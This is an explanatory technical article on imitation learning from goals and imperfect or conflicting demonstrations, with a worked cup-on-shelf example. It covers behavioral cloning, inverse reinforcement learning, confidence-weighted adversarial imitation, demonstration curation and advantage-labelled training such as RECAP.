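# Learning from a stated goal and imperfect, failed or conflicting demonstrations

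## When a stated goal and the demonstrations do not match

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or computer program learns a behavior from recorded examples of someone performing it. This is useful because people can often demonstrate tasks they could not program. An early success was ALVINN, a small neural network from Carnegie Mellon University that learned in the late 1980s to steer a vehicle from camera images. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, credit it with driving across North America.

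In many applications, the learner receives a goal as well as demonstrations. A household robot gets an instruction, for example, and a game-playing program gets a score. The goal and the demonstrations can conflict, because a demonstrator may have missed the goal, reached it by a risky route, or approached it differently from other demonstrators.

A demonstration is a recorded attempt at a task, as a sequence of situations and the actions someone took in them. For a language model, a worked example serves as a demonstration. A stated goal is an explicit description of the outcome a person wants. It may be an instruction, a success state (a condition that holds once the task is done, such as "the cup is on the top shelf") or a reward function, which scores situations or actions by how well they serve what the person wants. A stated constraint is an explicit limit on how the learner may reach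 the goal. The learner acquires a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, which in current systems is usually a trained network.

A demonstration shows a route to the goal in detail, which a success state does not, but it leaves the purpose of that route unclear. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a laptop to a person. The robot could infer from one curved path that it should stay close to the person, avoid the laptop, do both, or simply move in curves. The instruction "Stay away" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the laptop, the table or the person. Together, the path and the instruction often make the intended behavior clear. The method uses a language model to identify which parts of the scene are relevant to the instruction, then trains a reward function that changes little when anything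 else changes. It beat earlier language-conditioned methods by up to 15% and needed up to 4.7 times less data. This is a favorable case, though, because the demonstrator is doing roughly what the instruction asks.

### A cup, a shelf and a laptop

Suppose a person tells a robot arm to put a cup on the top shelf (the stated goal) without carrying it over a laptop (the stated constraint). A lamp that nobody mentioned also stands in the way. Several people have recorded ten demonstrations for the robot by steering the arm remotely.

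| Demonstrations | What happens | Reaches the stated goal | Keeps the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cup passes the lamp on the left, ends on the top shelf | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Cup passes the lamp on the right, ends on the top shelf | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Cup crosses the laptop, ends on the top shelf | Yes | No |
| 3 | Cup ends on the middle shelf | No | Yes |
| 1 | Cup falls on the way | No | Yes |

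Six attempts reach the goal, eight keep the constraint and four do both.

The four failed demonstrations do not all fail in the same way. In three of them, the movements are competent, but the cup ends up on a different shelf from the one in the instruction. In the fourth, the execution is clumsy: the grip slips and the cup falls. That attempt may have been heading for the top shelf until then, so its first half could be as useful as the first half of any success. A successful demonstration can also be clumsy, for example if the cup reaches the top shelf by a jerky, roundabout path.

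The two laptop crossings break the constraint, but sorting the recordings by outcome will put them among the successes. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that even natural human movements may violate a robot's safety constraints. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) lists a related problem, motions that the robot's body cannot perform, alongside mistakes and noise.

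Disagreement is a defect of the whole set of demonstrations, not of any single recording. Left of the lamp and right of the lamp may both be fine, but problems arise when one policy has to fit both. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) gives the example of drivers who adopt different strategies under identical conditions.

Faulty recordings are a separate problem from demonstrations that don't match the goal. A dropped cup and a frozen camera can both produce an unsuccessful episode, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, but only the dropped cup carries information about behavior. Automatic checks mostly catch recording faults. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,208 hours of robot trajectories and marked 135 hours, a little over 1%, for exclusion. Their checks look for sudden jumps in motion, extreme values,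 and mismatches between the robot's joints, its position and its commands. A smooth delivery to the middle shelf would presumably pass these checks even if the stated goal named a different shelf.

### What copying produces

The simplest way to learn from the ten recordings is behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats it as an ordinary regression problem, with no model of the reward. In the form that *Physical AI* gives for policies that output probabilities, training minimizes the loss

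$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $h$ is what the robot has observed so far, $g$ is the stated goal, $a$ is the action the demonstrator took, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable weights in the policy $\pi$. The loss falls as the policy gives more probability to the demonstrated action.

The goal appears in this formula only as an input. No term compares the action with the goal, so an action that led to the middle shelf counts as much as one that led to the top. All ten demonstrations also have the same instruction, so the network can't use $g$ to tell them apart.

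Suppose the task is a single choice among the five courses in the table. Let $f_i$ be the share of demonstrations that took course $i$ and $p_i$ the probability the policy gives it. Training then minimizes $-\sum_i f_i \log p_i$, which is smallest when $p_i = f_i$. A perfect clone therefore crosses the laptop in 20% of its attempts, stops at the middle shelf in 30%, drops the cup in 10% and follows the whole instruction in 40%. A larger network brings the policy closer to these figures but does not improve them.

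Real clones can do worse than that. If a policy outputs one action and is trained to minimize squared error, its best prediction is the mean of the demonstrated actions. If two of the four safe attempts swing 20 cm to the left of the lamp and two swing 20 cm to the right, a policy trained on only those four would learn the mean offset of zero and hit the lamp. *Physical AI* describes the same failure with a cup that one person grasps by the handle and another by the rim. Policies that can represent several distinct actions avoid the collision, but that flexibility also lets them reproduce the laptop crossings.

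Small errors also accumulate. A slightly misaligned grasp puts the robot in a situation that the demonstrations do not cover, so its next error is likely to be larger. Osa and colleagues treat this as a basic difference between imitation and ordinary supervised learning, in which one prediction does not change the next input. A low prediction error on recorded data therefore does not guarantee that the robot completes the task.

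According to *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), most existing methods still assume that all demonstrators are near-optimal or equally skilled. Its method instead estimates how much to trust each action, a quantity that others call a confidence score.

### What the goal alone produces

The opposite course is to set the demonstrations aside and optimize the goal. In reinforcement learning the learner tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to increase the expected return, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory:

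$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the reward is 1 at the moment the cup reaches the top shelf and 0 before that. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 90-step path around the laptop has a return of about 0.40 and a 60-step path over it about 0.55, so the learner has an incentive to take the route the person wanted to exclude. Adding the stated constraint removes that route, but the best remaining path may well clip the lamp. One can add a rule for the lamp, then one for how far the cup may tilt, then one for speed near a person's face. *Physical AI* makes the general point that conditions the reward does not measure stay unprotected. A program can compute the distance between two objects from their positions, but it needs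 other evidence to judge cleanliness.

The demonstrations already show much of what these extra rules would have to state. All four safe attempts steer around the lamp, though nobody asked for this. The three that end on the middle shelf may be just as good a guide to how firmly to hold a cup, and discarding them because they failed would lose that evidence too.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates how much a single demonstration can reveal about both ends and means. In its example, a robot crosses a small grid that contains a rug and a goal square. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, the robot may learn that walking on the rug is bad, but it learns nothing about the goal. A demonstrated path that goes around the rug and ends at the goal reveals more, because it rules out reward functions in which the rug is good, dirtying the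 rug is good, or the goal is bad.

Demonstrations can also shorten learning. A robot that starts without any may need an enormous number of attempts before it first puts a cup on the top shelf by accident. Osa and colleagues say that when a reward is available, the expert's role is to reduce this exploration. They cite a theoretical result by Sun and colleagues in which imitation reduces the number of samples needed by a potentially exponential factor.

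### Inferring what the demonstrator wanted

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behavior. The learner then optimizes that function instead of copying the recorded actions or following a stated reward. This is appealing because a purpose carries over to new situations better than a list of movements does. For example, the goal of keeping clear of a lamp still applies after the lamp moves.

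Many reward functions explain the same behavior. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behavior, because it makes every action equally good. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that some differences between these reward functions are harmless, such as doubling every reward. Others change the best policy, but perhaps only in situations that no demonstrator visited.

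People also make mistakes, so the method needs a model of how behavior departs from what someone wants. The usual one is the noisily rational demonstrator, who chooses better trajectories more often but not always:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(k\,R(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp(k\,R(\tau'))}$$

$R(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$, and the sum runs over every trajectory the person could have produced. The parameter $k$, which most papers write as β, measures how reliable the person is. At $k = 0$ every trajectory is equally likely, and as $k$ grows, the probability that the person picks the best one approaches 1. If one trajectory has a return 1 higher than another, it is about 2.7 times as likely at $k = 1$ and about 20 times as likely at $k = 3$.

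Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person comes, on average, within a fixed margin of the best reward, and assuming as little else as possible. A wider margin means a lower $k$. The simple form fits tasks in which each action has one certain result, but Gleave and Toyer warn that using it when results depend on chance leads to risk-seeking behavior. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from people's preferences between a model's outputs, reports that the formula remains the standard model, usually with $k$ held fixed.

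In the cup example, if the five courses in the table are the only options and the reward can vary freely, the model assigns the highest return to the middle shelf, which has three demonstrations. Its return is $\ln(3/2)/k$ higher than that of each course with two. This result is awkward because the model treats errors as random, so the same error made by three people counts as evidence of a preference.

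One can instead fix the reward to match the instruction, with a return of 1 for the two safe courses and 0 for the other three, and find the $k$ that best fits the demonstrations. The log-likelihood of the ten demonstrations is $4k - 10\ln(2e^k + 3)$, which peaks at $k = 0$ because 40% of the attempts took a safe course, the same share expected from choosing at random among the five.

That verdict depends heavily on the list of options. A person steering a robot arm can do far more than five things with a cup, and most of them are unacceptable. If there are 1,000 equally distinct options and only two are acceptable, the same 40% gives $k \approx 5.8$, which makes the demonstrators look skilled. Jeon and colleagues point out that nobody observes the set of options in a demonstration, so the designer has to assume one and may get it wrong.

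The features in the model can be wrong too. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, consider a person who pushes a cup-carrying arm down toward the table when none of the robot's candidate objectives includes distance to the table. A learner with a fixed $k$ would choose whichever wrong objective best fits the push. Their robot estimates $k$ along with the objective, and a low $k$ under every candidate is a sign that the candidates are inadequate. They acknowledge that this sign is not fully reliable, because a missing objective can look like slight noise in the person's input, and it may take much more input before no candidate can explain all of it.

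The stated goal can also be wrong. Jeon and colleagues treat a written reward function as one more approximately rational choice, made by a person who may have chosen badly. The three people who used the middle shelf may have known that the top one is loose, in which case the goal is at fault. They may have misheard, in which case the demonstrators are at fault. Or the arm may have been unable to reach any higher, and the fault is in the robot's model of the task, which leaves that limit out. The recordings look the same in all three cases, but the right response differs.

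## Weighting demonstrations by how far they can be trusted

Behavioral cloning gives every recorded action equal weight. If the stated goal is right and the demonstrators differ only in how well they pursued it, an obvious fix is to give better actions more weight. The weight usually comes from a confidence score, which estimates the probability that a demonstrated action or trajectory comes from an optimal policy. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) shows how to use these scores when only a few demonstrations have them, and several later methods build on its derivation.

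### From scores to weights

Let $x$ stand for a situation together with the action someone took in it. Wu and colleagues assume that a share $\alpha$ of the recorded pairs comes from an optimal policy and the rest from any number of worse ones:

$$p(x) = \alpha\, p_{\text{opt}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{non}}(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often the pair occurs in the data, while $p_{\text{opt}}$ and $p_{\text{non}}$ are its frequencies under the optimal policy and the others. The score is $r(x) = p(\text{optimal} \mid x)$. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution that the learner should imitate:

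$$p_{\text{opt}}(x) = \frac{r(x)\,p(x)}{\alpha}$$

Each pair gets the weight $r(x)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the mean score over the data, so we can compute the weights from the scores alone. The weight is above 1 for a pair that scores above the mean and below 1 for one that scores below it.

Suppose someone scores the ten cup demonstrations, one score per trajectory, and all ten are equally long. The mean score is 0.53.

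| Demonstrations | Score | Share before weighting | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 safe routes to the top shelf | 0.9 | 40% | 68% |
| 2 routes over the laptop | 0.5 | 20% | 19% |
| 3 deliveries to the middle shelf | 0.2 | 30% | 11% |
| 1 dropped cup | 0.1 | 10% | 2% |

A policy that matched the weighted data would put the cup on the top shelf 87% of the time, up from 60%. It would still cross the laptop almost as often as before, because the crossings' score of 0.5 is close to the average, so weighting hardly changes their share. Reducing the crossings to 1% would require a score of about 0.02, and only a score of zero would eliminate them. A scorer who looked only at where the cup ended up would presumably give them 0.9 as well, and their share would rise to 30%. Weighting can make violations rarer, but enforcing a stated constraint requires a separate mechanism.

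### Adversarial imitation with a few scores

The weights could go straight into the behavioral cloning loss. Wu and colleagues put them into adversarial imitation instead, where the learner also practices in the environment and so meets the consequences of its own errors. The standard version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains two networks against each other. One is the policy. The other, the discriminator $D$, estimates the probability that a given pair came from the policy and not from a demonstration. The objective is

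$$\min_\theta \max_w \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\log D_w(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{opt}}}[\log(1-D_w(x))]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the distribution of pairs that the policy produces, and $\theta$ and $w$ are the adjustable weights of the two networks. Training alternates between them. The policy makes some attempts, the discriminator learns to separate these from the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then improves the policy with $-\log D(x)$ as its reward.

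For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is $p_\theta/(p_\theta + p_{\text{opt}})$. If the demonstrators take an action three times as often as the policy does, $D$ is 0.25 and the reward is about 1.39, so the policy learns to take that action more often. Once the two distributions match, $D$ is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 everywhere, so changing the policy would not increase the reward. The policy learns to match flawed demonstrations in the same way. The weighted version multiplies the demonstration term by $r(x)/\alpha$.

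That requires a score for every pair, and scoring is expensive. The first of the two methods in the paper, two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL), begins by filling in the missing scores with a classifier $g$. If $\ell$ is a loss that is small when its input is large and positive, the usual classification loss for a scored pair is $r\,\ell(g) + (1-r)\,\ell(-g)$. This can be rewritten as

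$$r\,[\ell(g) - \ell(-g)] + \ell(-g)$$

The last term contains no score, so unscored pairs can help estimate it with less noise. With a logistic loss, the classifier's output converts directly into a probability, which is used as the missing score. Some common losses, such as the hinge loss, are unsuitable because they separate the classes without giving reliable probabilities. The second step runs weighted adversarial imitation on all the data.

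Errors in the predicted scores carry over into that second step. The alternative, IC-GAIL, avoids this by leaving the demonstrations as they are and mixing bad behavior into the learner's side of the comparison. The discriminator compares the raw data $p$ with the blend $\alpha p_\theta + (1-\alpha)p_{\text{non}}$. If the blend matches the data, the policy must match $p_{\text{opt}}$. Weighting the scored pairs by $1-r$ gives an estimate of $p_{\text{non}}$ for the blend.

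For the cup, the blend would be 53% the learner's own attempts and 47% non-optimal behavior, about half of which is deliveries to the middle shelf. The blend matches the ten demonstrations only when the learner's own attempts have the weighted shares in the table, so both methods have the same target. IC-GAIL learns more slowly because, when $\alpha$ is small, the learner's attempts are a minor part of the blend and barely affect the reward. Wu and colleagues therefore kept the learner's share from falling below a threshold, which they set at 0.7. This biases the target, and the safe routes in the cup example would end up at 53% instead of 68%.

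Their experiments used walking and running bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained one optimal policy, saved two half-trained ones, and took equal amounts of data from all three. Only 20% of the pairs had scores. Both methods beat ordinary GAIL by a large margin, whether GAIL used all the data or only the scored part. They also beat a version that weighted the scored pairs and ignored the rest, so the unscored data helped. IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy in four tasks. The gains were smaller for a two-legged walker, perhaps because it had too few scored pairs.

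These problems are small by current standards, and the scores came from a classifier that the researchers had already trained on the demonstration data, not from people. When the researchers added random noise to the scores in one task, both methods still worked well. But independent noise partly averages out over thousands of pairs, while a human scorer's errors are more likely to be biased in one direction.

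### Where the scores come from

Wu and colleagues argue that scoring a demonstration is easier than performing one. A basketball fan can recognize a good play without being able to make it. But *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) points out that people use scales differently, so a cautious person may give the same demonstration a lower score than an optimist would.

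If a scorer halves every score, the weights stay the same, because $\alpha$ halves too. Bunching the scores near the middle does more harm. A scorer who gives the cup demonstrations 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 has put them in nearly the right order, but the safe routes now get only 48% of the weight.

Asking for a ranking avoids the scale problem, but a ranking does not show how much better one demonstration is than the next. Zhang and colleagues had only rankings when they compared their method with two older ones, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, so they gave the older methods evenly spaced scores, from 1 for the best demonstration to 0 for the worst. Both older methods did poorly, probably because the real gaps were uneven. If the four groups of cup demonstrations are scored the same way, they get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and the laptop routes come out at 21%, slightly more than with no weighting.

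Their own method learns the scores and the policy together, in a two-level optimization. It needs rankings for only a few trajectories, 5% in the experiments. The inner level is a form of adversarial imitation that also produces a reward function, trained on demonstrations weighted by the current scores. The outer level checks whether that reward function puts the ranked trajectories in the right order. Each round has three steps:

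1. Make a trial update of the imitation model with the current scores.
2. Work out how each score affected the ordering mistakes, and adjust the scores to reduce them.
3. Update the model for real with the new scores.

The method had the highest average return in all four test environments, including a real robot arm that carried a bottle past an obstacle. Its lead over the next-best method was statistically significant on the real arm and on a simulated reaching task, but not in the other two simulations.

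Scores can also come from another robot's demonstrations. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022) start with scored demonstrations from one robot and unscored ones from another. Two encoder networks map both robots' data into a shared representation, where adversarial training makes their short action sequences indistinguishable. A score predictor trained on the first robot can then score the second robot's demonstrations. Matching sequences instead of single actions preserves order, which matters in tasks like making a burger, where the bottom bun comes before the patty.

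They transferred scores from a simulated arm with seven joints to one with five, which had to reach the center of a plate. When the only flaw in the bad demonstrations was slowness, the success rate was 92.8%, compared with 42.8% for unweighted GAIL and 100% with the true scores. When the bad demonstrations included collisions and the recorded variables were harder to match between the arms, the success rate was 52.4%, compared with 21.2% for unweighted GAIL and 59.6% with the true scores. In that second setting, even the true scores would have prevented only a small share of the remaining failures. The method also assumes that every situation and action on one robot has a counterpart on the other.

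The easiest way to judge how far a demonstration can be trusted is from its movement. In *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning*, Bu, Li and colleagues (2024) measure the angle between the gripper's direction of movement and the direction of its target. Movement straight at the target gets a high score, and movement beyond a chosen "noise angle" gets zero. Noise angles between 20° and 60° worked best in their grasping task.

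They then compared two ways of treating the noise. Filtering weights each action by $r/\alpha$, so an action with a score of zero is ignored. Penalizing uses the IC-GAIL construction, which gives such actions a negative reward. On average across eight combinations of good, slow and failed demonstrations, filtering raised the success rate by 30.1 percentage points over unweighted learning, and penalizing raised it by 40.3.

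Bu and colleagues also concluded that penalizing comes closer than filtering to what the demonstrators intended. The demonstrators had to finish quickly, and the reward function learned with penalties gave lower totals to longer demonstrations (a correlation of −0.92). With filtering, the correlation was 0.46, so longer demonstrations tended to get higher totals. The demonstrators were also told not to touch the table. In a hundred trials, the robot touched it 17 times after filtering and still touched it 8 times after penalizing.

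A rule this simple makes assumptions about the task, and Bu and colleagues acknowledge that obstacles are a problem for it. In the cup example, if the laptop lies on the straight line to the shelf, crossing it gets the highest score and the detour counts as noise. A stated goal can provide better-founded scores through a value function, which estimates how much progress an action makes.

### Selecting demonstrations by their effect on the policy

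Robot learning now often uses a coarser form of weighting, which either keeps each demonstration in the training set or removes it. One reason is that large datasets are uneven in quality. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenVLA's developers gave much less weight to DROID, a collection of 76,000 demonstrations, because it was hurting performance. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a language instruction into robot actions.

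Their method needs no labels. It estimates how much each demonstration adds to the mutual information between situations $S$ and actions $A$:

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The quantity is high when the robot's actions vary widely overall but are predictable in each situation, which makes the behavior easier to clone. On a simulated can-moving task, policies trained on the filtered data did over 10% better than those trained on all the data. On a real task of putting a pen in a cup, keeping all the data worked slightly better than keeping the best half.

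The formula doesn't include the goal, so three smooth, consistent deliveries to the wrong shelf might score well. Hejna and colleagues assume that every demonstration succeeds, and they warn that a robot that stands still would score well because it is predictable.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, tie the score to results. They estimate how the policy's expected return $J$ would change if training gave a demonstration $\xi$ slightly more weight $\epsilon$:

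$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{dJ(\pi_\theta)}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}$$

Retraining once per demonstration to measure its effect would be far too slow, so the method uses influence functions, which approximate the effect from the trained network's gradients. It runs the policy repeatedly (25 times for the real robot tasks) and marks each run +1 for success or −1 for failure. It then traces the actions in each run back to the demonstrations that made them more likely, and removes demonstrations that mostly contributed to failures.

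One of their tests shows that demonstrations that look worse can be more useful. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and one third picked it up and moved it first. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable but didn't change how the bin looked. A policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed every time. When it was trained only on demonstrations selected by influence, it succeeded in 84–88% of runs. Selection by mutual information kept too many sliding demonstrations, because the pick-up demonstrations varied more and so looked worse by that measure. Agia and colleagues also found that hand-designed quality measures can do worse than choosing demonstrations at random, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) repeats this finding.

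How much selecting demonstrations helps depends on the task. In their simulated tests, about 15% of the data was enough for lifting a cube, whereas removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse at fitting a nut onto a peg. The same selected data also improved π0, another vision-language-action model, which suggests that broad pretraining had not taught it to ignore poor demonstrations. *ATHENA* (2026) adapts this kind of scoring to π0 itself and to training on several tasks at once.

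A small set of trusted examples can replace the test runs. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, score each recorded action by whether training on it would push the network in the same direction as training on some action in a trusted set. They average the scores over each trajectory and keep the best trajectories. They tested this on 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a can in a bin, with ten successes as the trusted set. Of the data they kept, 99.4% came from successful attempts, and the resulting policy succeeded 99.2% of the time, against 76.0% for the best competing selection method. However, they set the number of trajectories to keep to the true number of successes, which a real project might not know.

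Lee and colleagues keep or discard whole demonstrations because they found that choosing actions one by one kept too many grasps and too few of the reaching movements before them. The drawback is that this would discard all of the demonstration with the dropped cup, including its good first half.

All of these selection methods also depend on someone's definition of success. If a test run scores +1 whenever the cup reaches the top shelf, the laptop demonstrations are credited for reaching it. A set of trusted examples is more flexible because a person can leave those demonstrations out.

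### When no demonstration is good

Removing the six cup demonstrations that reached the top shelf leaves three deliveries to the middle shelf, scored 0.2 each, and one dropped cup, scored 0.1. The mean score $\alpha$ is then 0.175, and weighting raises the middle shelf's share from 75% to 86%, so the learner more reliably delivers cups to the wrong shelf. The low scores don't prevent this because dividing by $\alpha$ rescales them to average 1, and no set of weights can add a movement that nobody made. A low $\alpha$ is still a useful warning sign if the scores are on a meaningful scale.

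Results are better when the demonstrations are poor overall but good in places. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the optimal data from a simulated four-legged walking task, their method still learned a significantly better policy than its competitors, because some of the remaining demonstrations were better than others. The researchers say that the data must contain something useful.

Going beyond the best demonstration requires learning what made some attempts better than others. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, do this with a method called T-REX. It takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and fits a reward function under which the higher-ranked of any two has the higher return. The probability that trajectory $j$ ranks above trajectory $i$ is

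$$P(i \prec j) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\tau_j)}{\exp \hat R(\tau_i) + \exp \hat R(\tau_j)}$$

where $\hat R$ is the total predicted reward. This is the noisily rational model with two options and $k = 1$. The ranking also rules out the trivial reward of zero everywhere. Reinforcement learning then optimizes the fitted reward, and nothing ties the policy to the demonstrated actions.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, with twelve demonstrations per game from partly trained programs. It beat the best demonstration in seven. In Breakout it scored 221, where the best demonstration had scored 32. In Hero it scored zero, although the best demonstration had reached 13,235. In Pong the fitted reward favored long games with no clear winner. In Q\*bert the program scored 32,346, against a best demonstration of 800, by finding a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations.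 The fitted reward tracked the real score poorly in that game, so the result is hard to attribute to a good understanding of the goal.

T-REX can learn from rankings that contain some errors. In a simulated hopping task, it tolerated about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order. When Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations, the workers ranked 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. The workers had read a short description of each game's goal before judging, so the stated goal influenced the training data through their judgments.

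## Using the goal to judge each demonstrated action

Most of the scores in the previous section came from people or from simple cues such as the direction of movement. A learner with a stated goal can also use that goal to estimate how much each action helped. It can then keep the good first half of the dropped-cup attempt, which it couldn't do with a single score for the whole demonstration.

The usual tool is a value function, which estimates how much reward or progress to expect from each situation. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's usual behavior in the same situation, according to the value function.

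### The Q-filter

An early method of this kind is the Q-filter, which Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, used to train a simulated robot arm. The learner practices the task and gets a reward for reaching the stated goal. From this practice it trains a critic, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the learner's own policy $\pi$ from then on. The learner also imitates the demonstrations, but only where the critic rates the demonstrated action above the policy's own choice:

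$$L_{BC} = \sum_i \|\pi(s_i) - a_i\|^2 \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[Q(s_i,a_i) > Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\right]$$

The last factor is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. While the policy is still poor, most demonstrated actions pass this test if the critic is reasonable. As the policy improves, fewer pass and the imitation fades out.

With 100 demonstrations, the learner stacked three blocks in 99% of attempts, compared with 1% for behavioral cloning. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations never succeeded. The filter's contribution to this result is less clear. Removing it slowed learning on three blocks, but the results on taller towers were mixed. Removing the imitation loss altogether did much more harm, and the learner then never succeeded on the taller towers. Nair and colleagues had also discarded more than half of their recorded stacking demonstrations by hand, because the tower fell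 when they released a block.

The filter depends on a critic that starts out untrained. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) reports that a Q-filter did worse in every test than gradually reducing the imitation loss, possibly because the critic's early errors blocked useful guidance. *SCAPE* (2021) notes that switching the loss on and off can also make training oscillate instead of settling.

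### RECAP: labeling actions instead of discarding them

*π\*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's announcement of a newer method, illustrates why judging single actions is hard. A robot making espresso picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at a bad angle. Some time later, it cannot fit the portafilter into the machine because of that earlier grasp.

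The method is called RECAP, and Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe it in full. It starts with a vision-language-action model that has already learned from demonstrations, then repeats four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert may take over the controls to correct a mistake.
2. A value function trains on all the data so far to predict how many steps remain until success.
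3. Each action gets a label, positive or negative, according to its advantage.
4. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra piece of text in its input. In deployment the input always contains the positive label.

The outcome label is enough to define the reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

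$C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. The value $V(o_t)$ of what the robot observes at step $t$ is therefore minus the expected number of remaining steps, and much lower if failure is likely. The advantage compares this prediction with what happened over the next $N$ steps:

$$A(o_t,a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

When RECAP fine-tunes the model on a particular task, $N$ is 50. Suppose the value is −100 as the arm reaches for the cup, meaning that success is about 100 steps away. If the value 50 steps later is −40, the advantage is −50 − 40 + 100 = 10, because the robot is ten steps further ahead than expected. If instead the cup has started to slip by then and the value is −150, the advantage is −100. The slip also lowers the advantage of actions shortly before it, but not of those more than 50 steps earlier, so much of the dropped-cup attempt stays usable.

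In the initial training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, the sum runs to the end of the attempt. This estimate takes less compute but is noisier, and a failure lowers the advantage of every action before it.

An action gets a positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. Amin and colleagues set the thresholds so that about 30% of the data passed in the initial training, and about 40% of the robot's own attempts passed in fine-tuning. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they let only about 10% pass. Expert corrections always get a positive label. All the demonstrations in the first round of fine-tuning for a task do too, and labeling them this way gave slightly better results.

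#### Why the positive label improves the policy

The theory comes from *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025). The method multiplies the probability of each action under a policy by a non-negative function that increases with the action's advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The paper proves that the new policy's expected return is at least as high as the old one's.

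RECAP uses the probability that an action gets a positive label, $I$, as this function. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to how much more common the action is among positive examples than in the data as a whole. This gives the improved policy:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o,\ell) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o,\ell)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I,o,\ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o,\ell)}\right)^{\beta}$$

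Here $\ell$ is the instruction, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the label counts. One network can represent $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ both with and without the label, because training omits the label 30% of the time. At $\beta = 1$ the formula reduces to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I,o,\ell)$, so the robot only has to run the network with the positive label.

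Suppose that 40% of recorded grasps are firm and 60% are loose, and that 70% of the firm ones and 20% of the loose ones have positive labels. Then 70% of the positively labeled grasps are firm, so the policy grips firmly 40% of the time without the label and 70% of the time with it. With the label and $\beta = 2$, it grips firmly 89% of the time. Higher values of $\beta$ push the policy toward extreme actions, and Amin and colleagues found that this could make the robot's motions too aggressive. They mostly relied on the threshold instead, and used $\beta$ between 1.5 and 2.5 where it helped.

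The proof assumes the advantages are correct. The data covers only situations that people or earlier policies reached, so the improvement becomes less certain as the new policy moves away from those situations.

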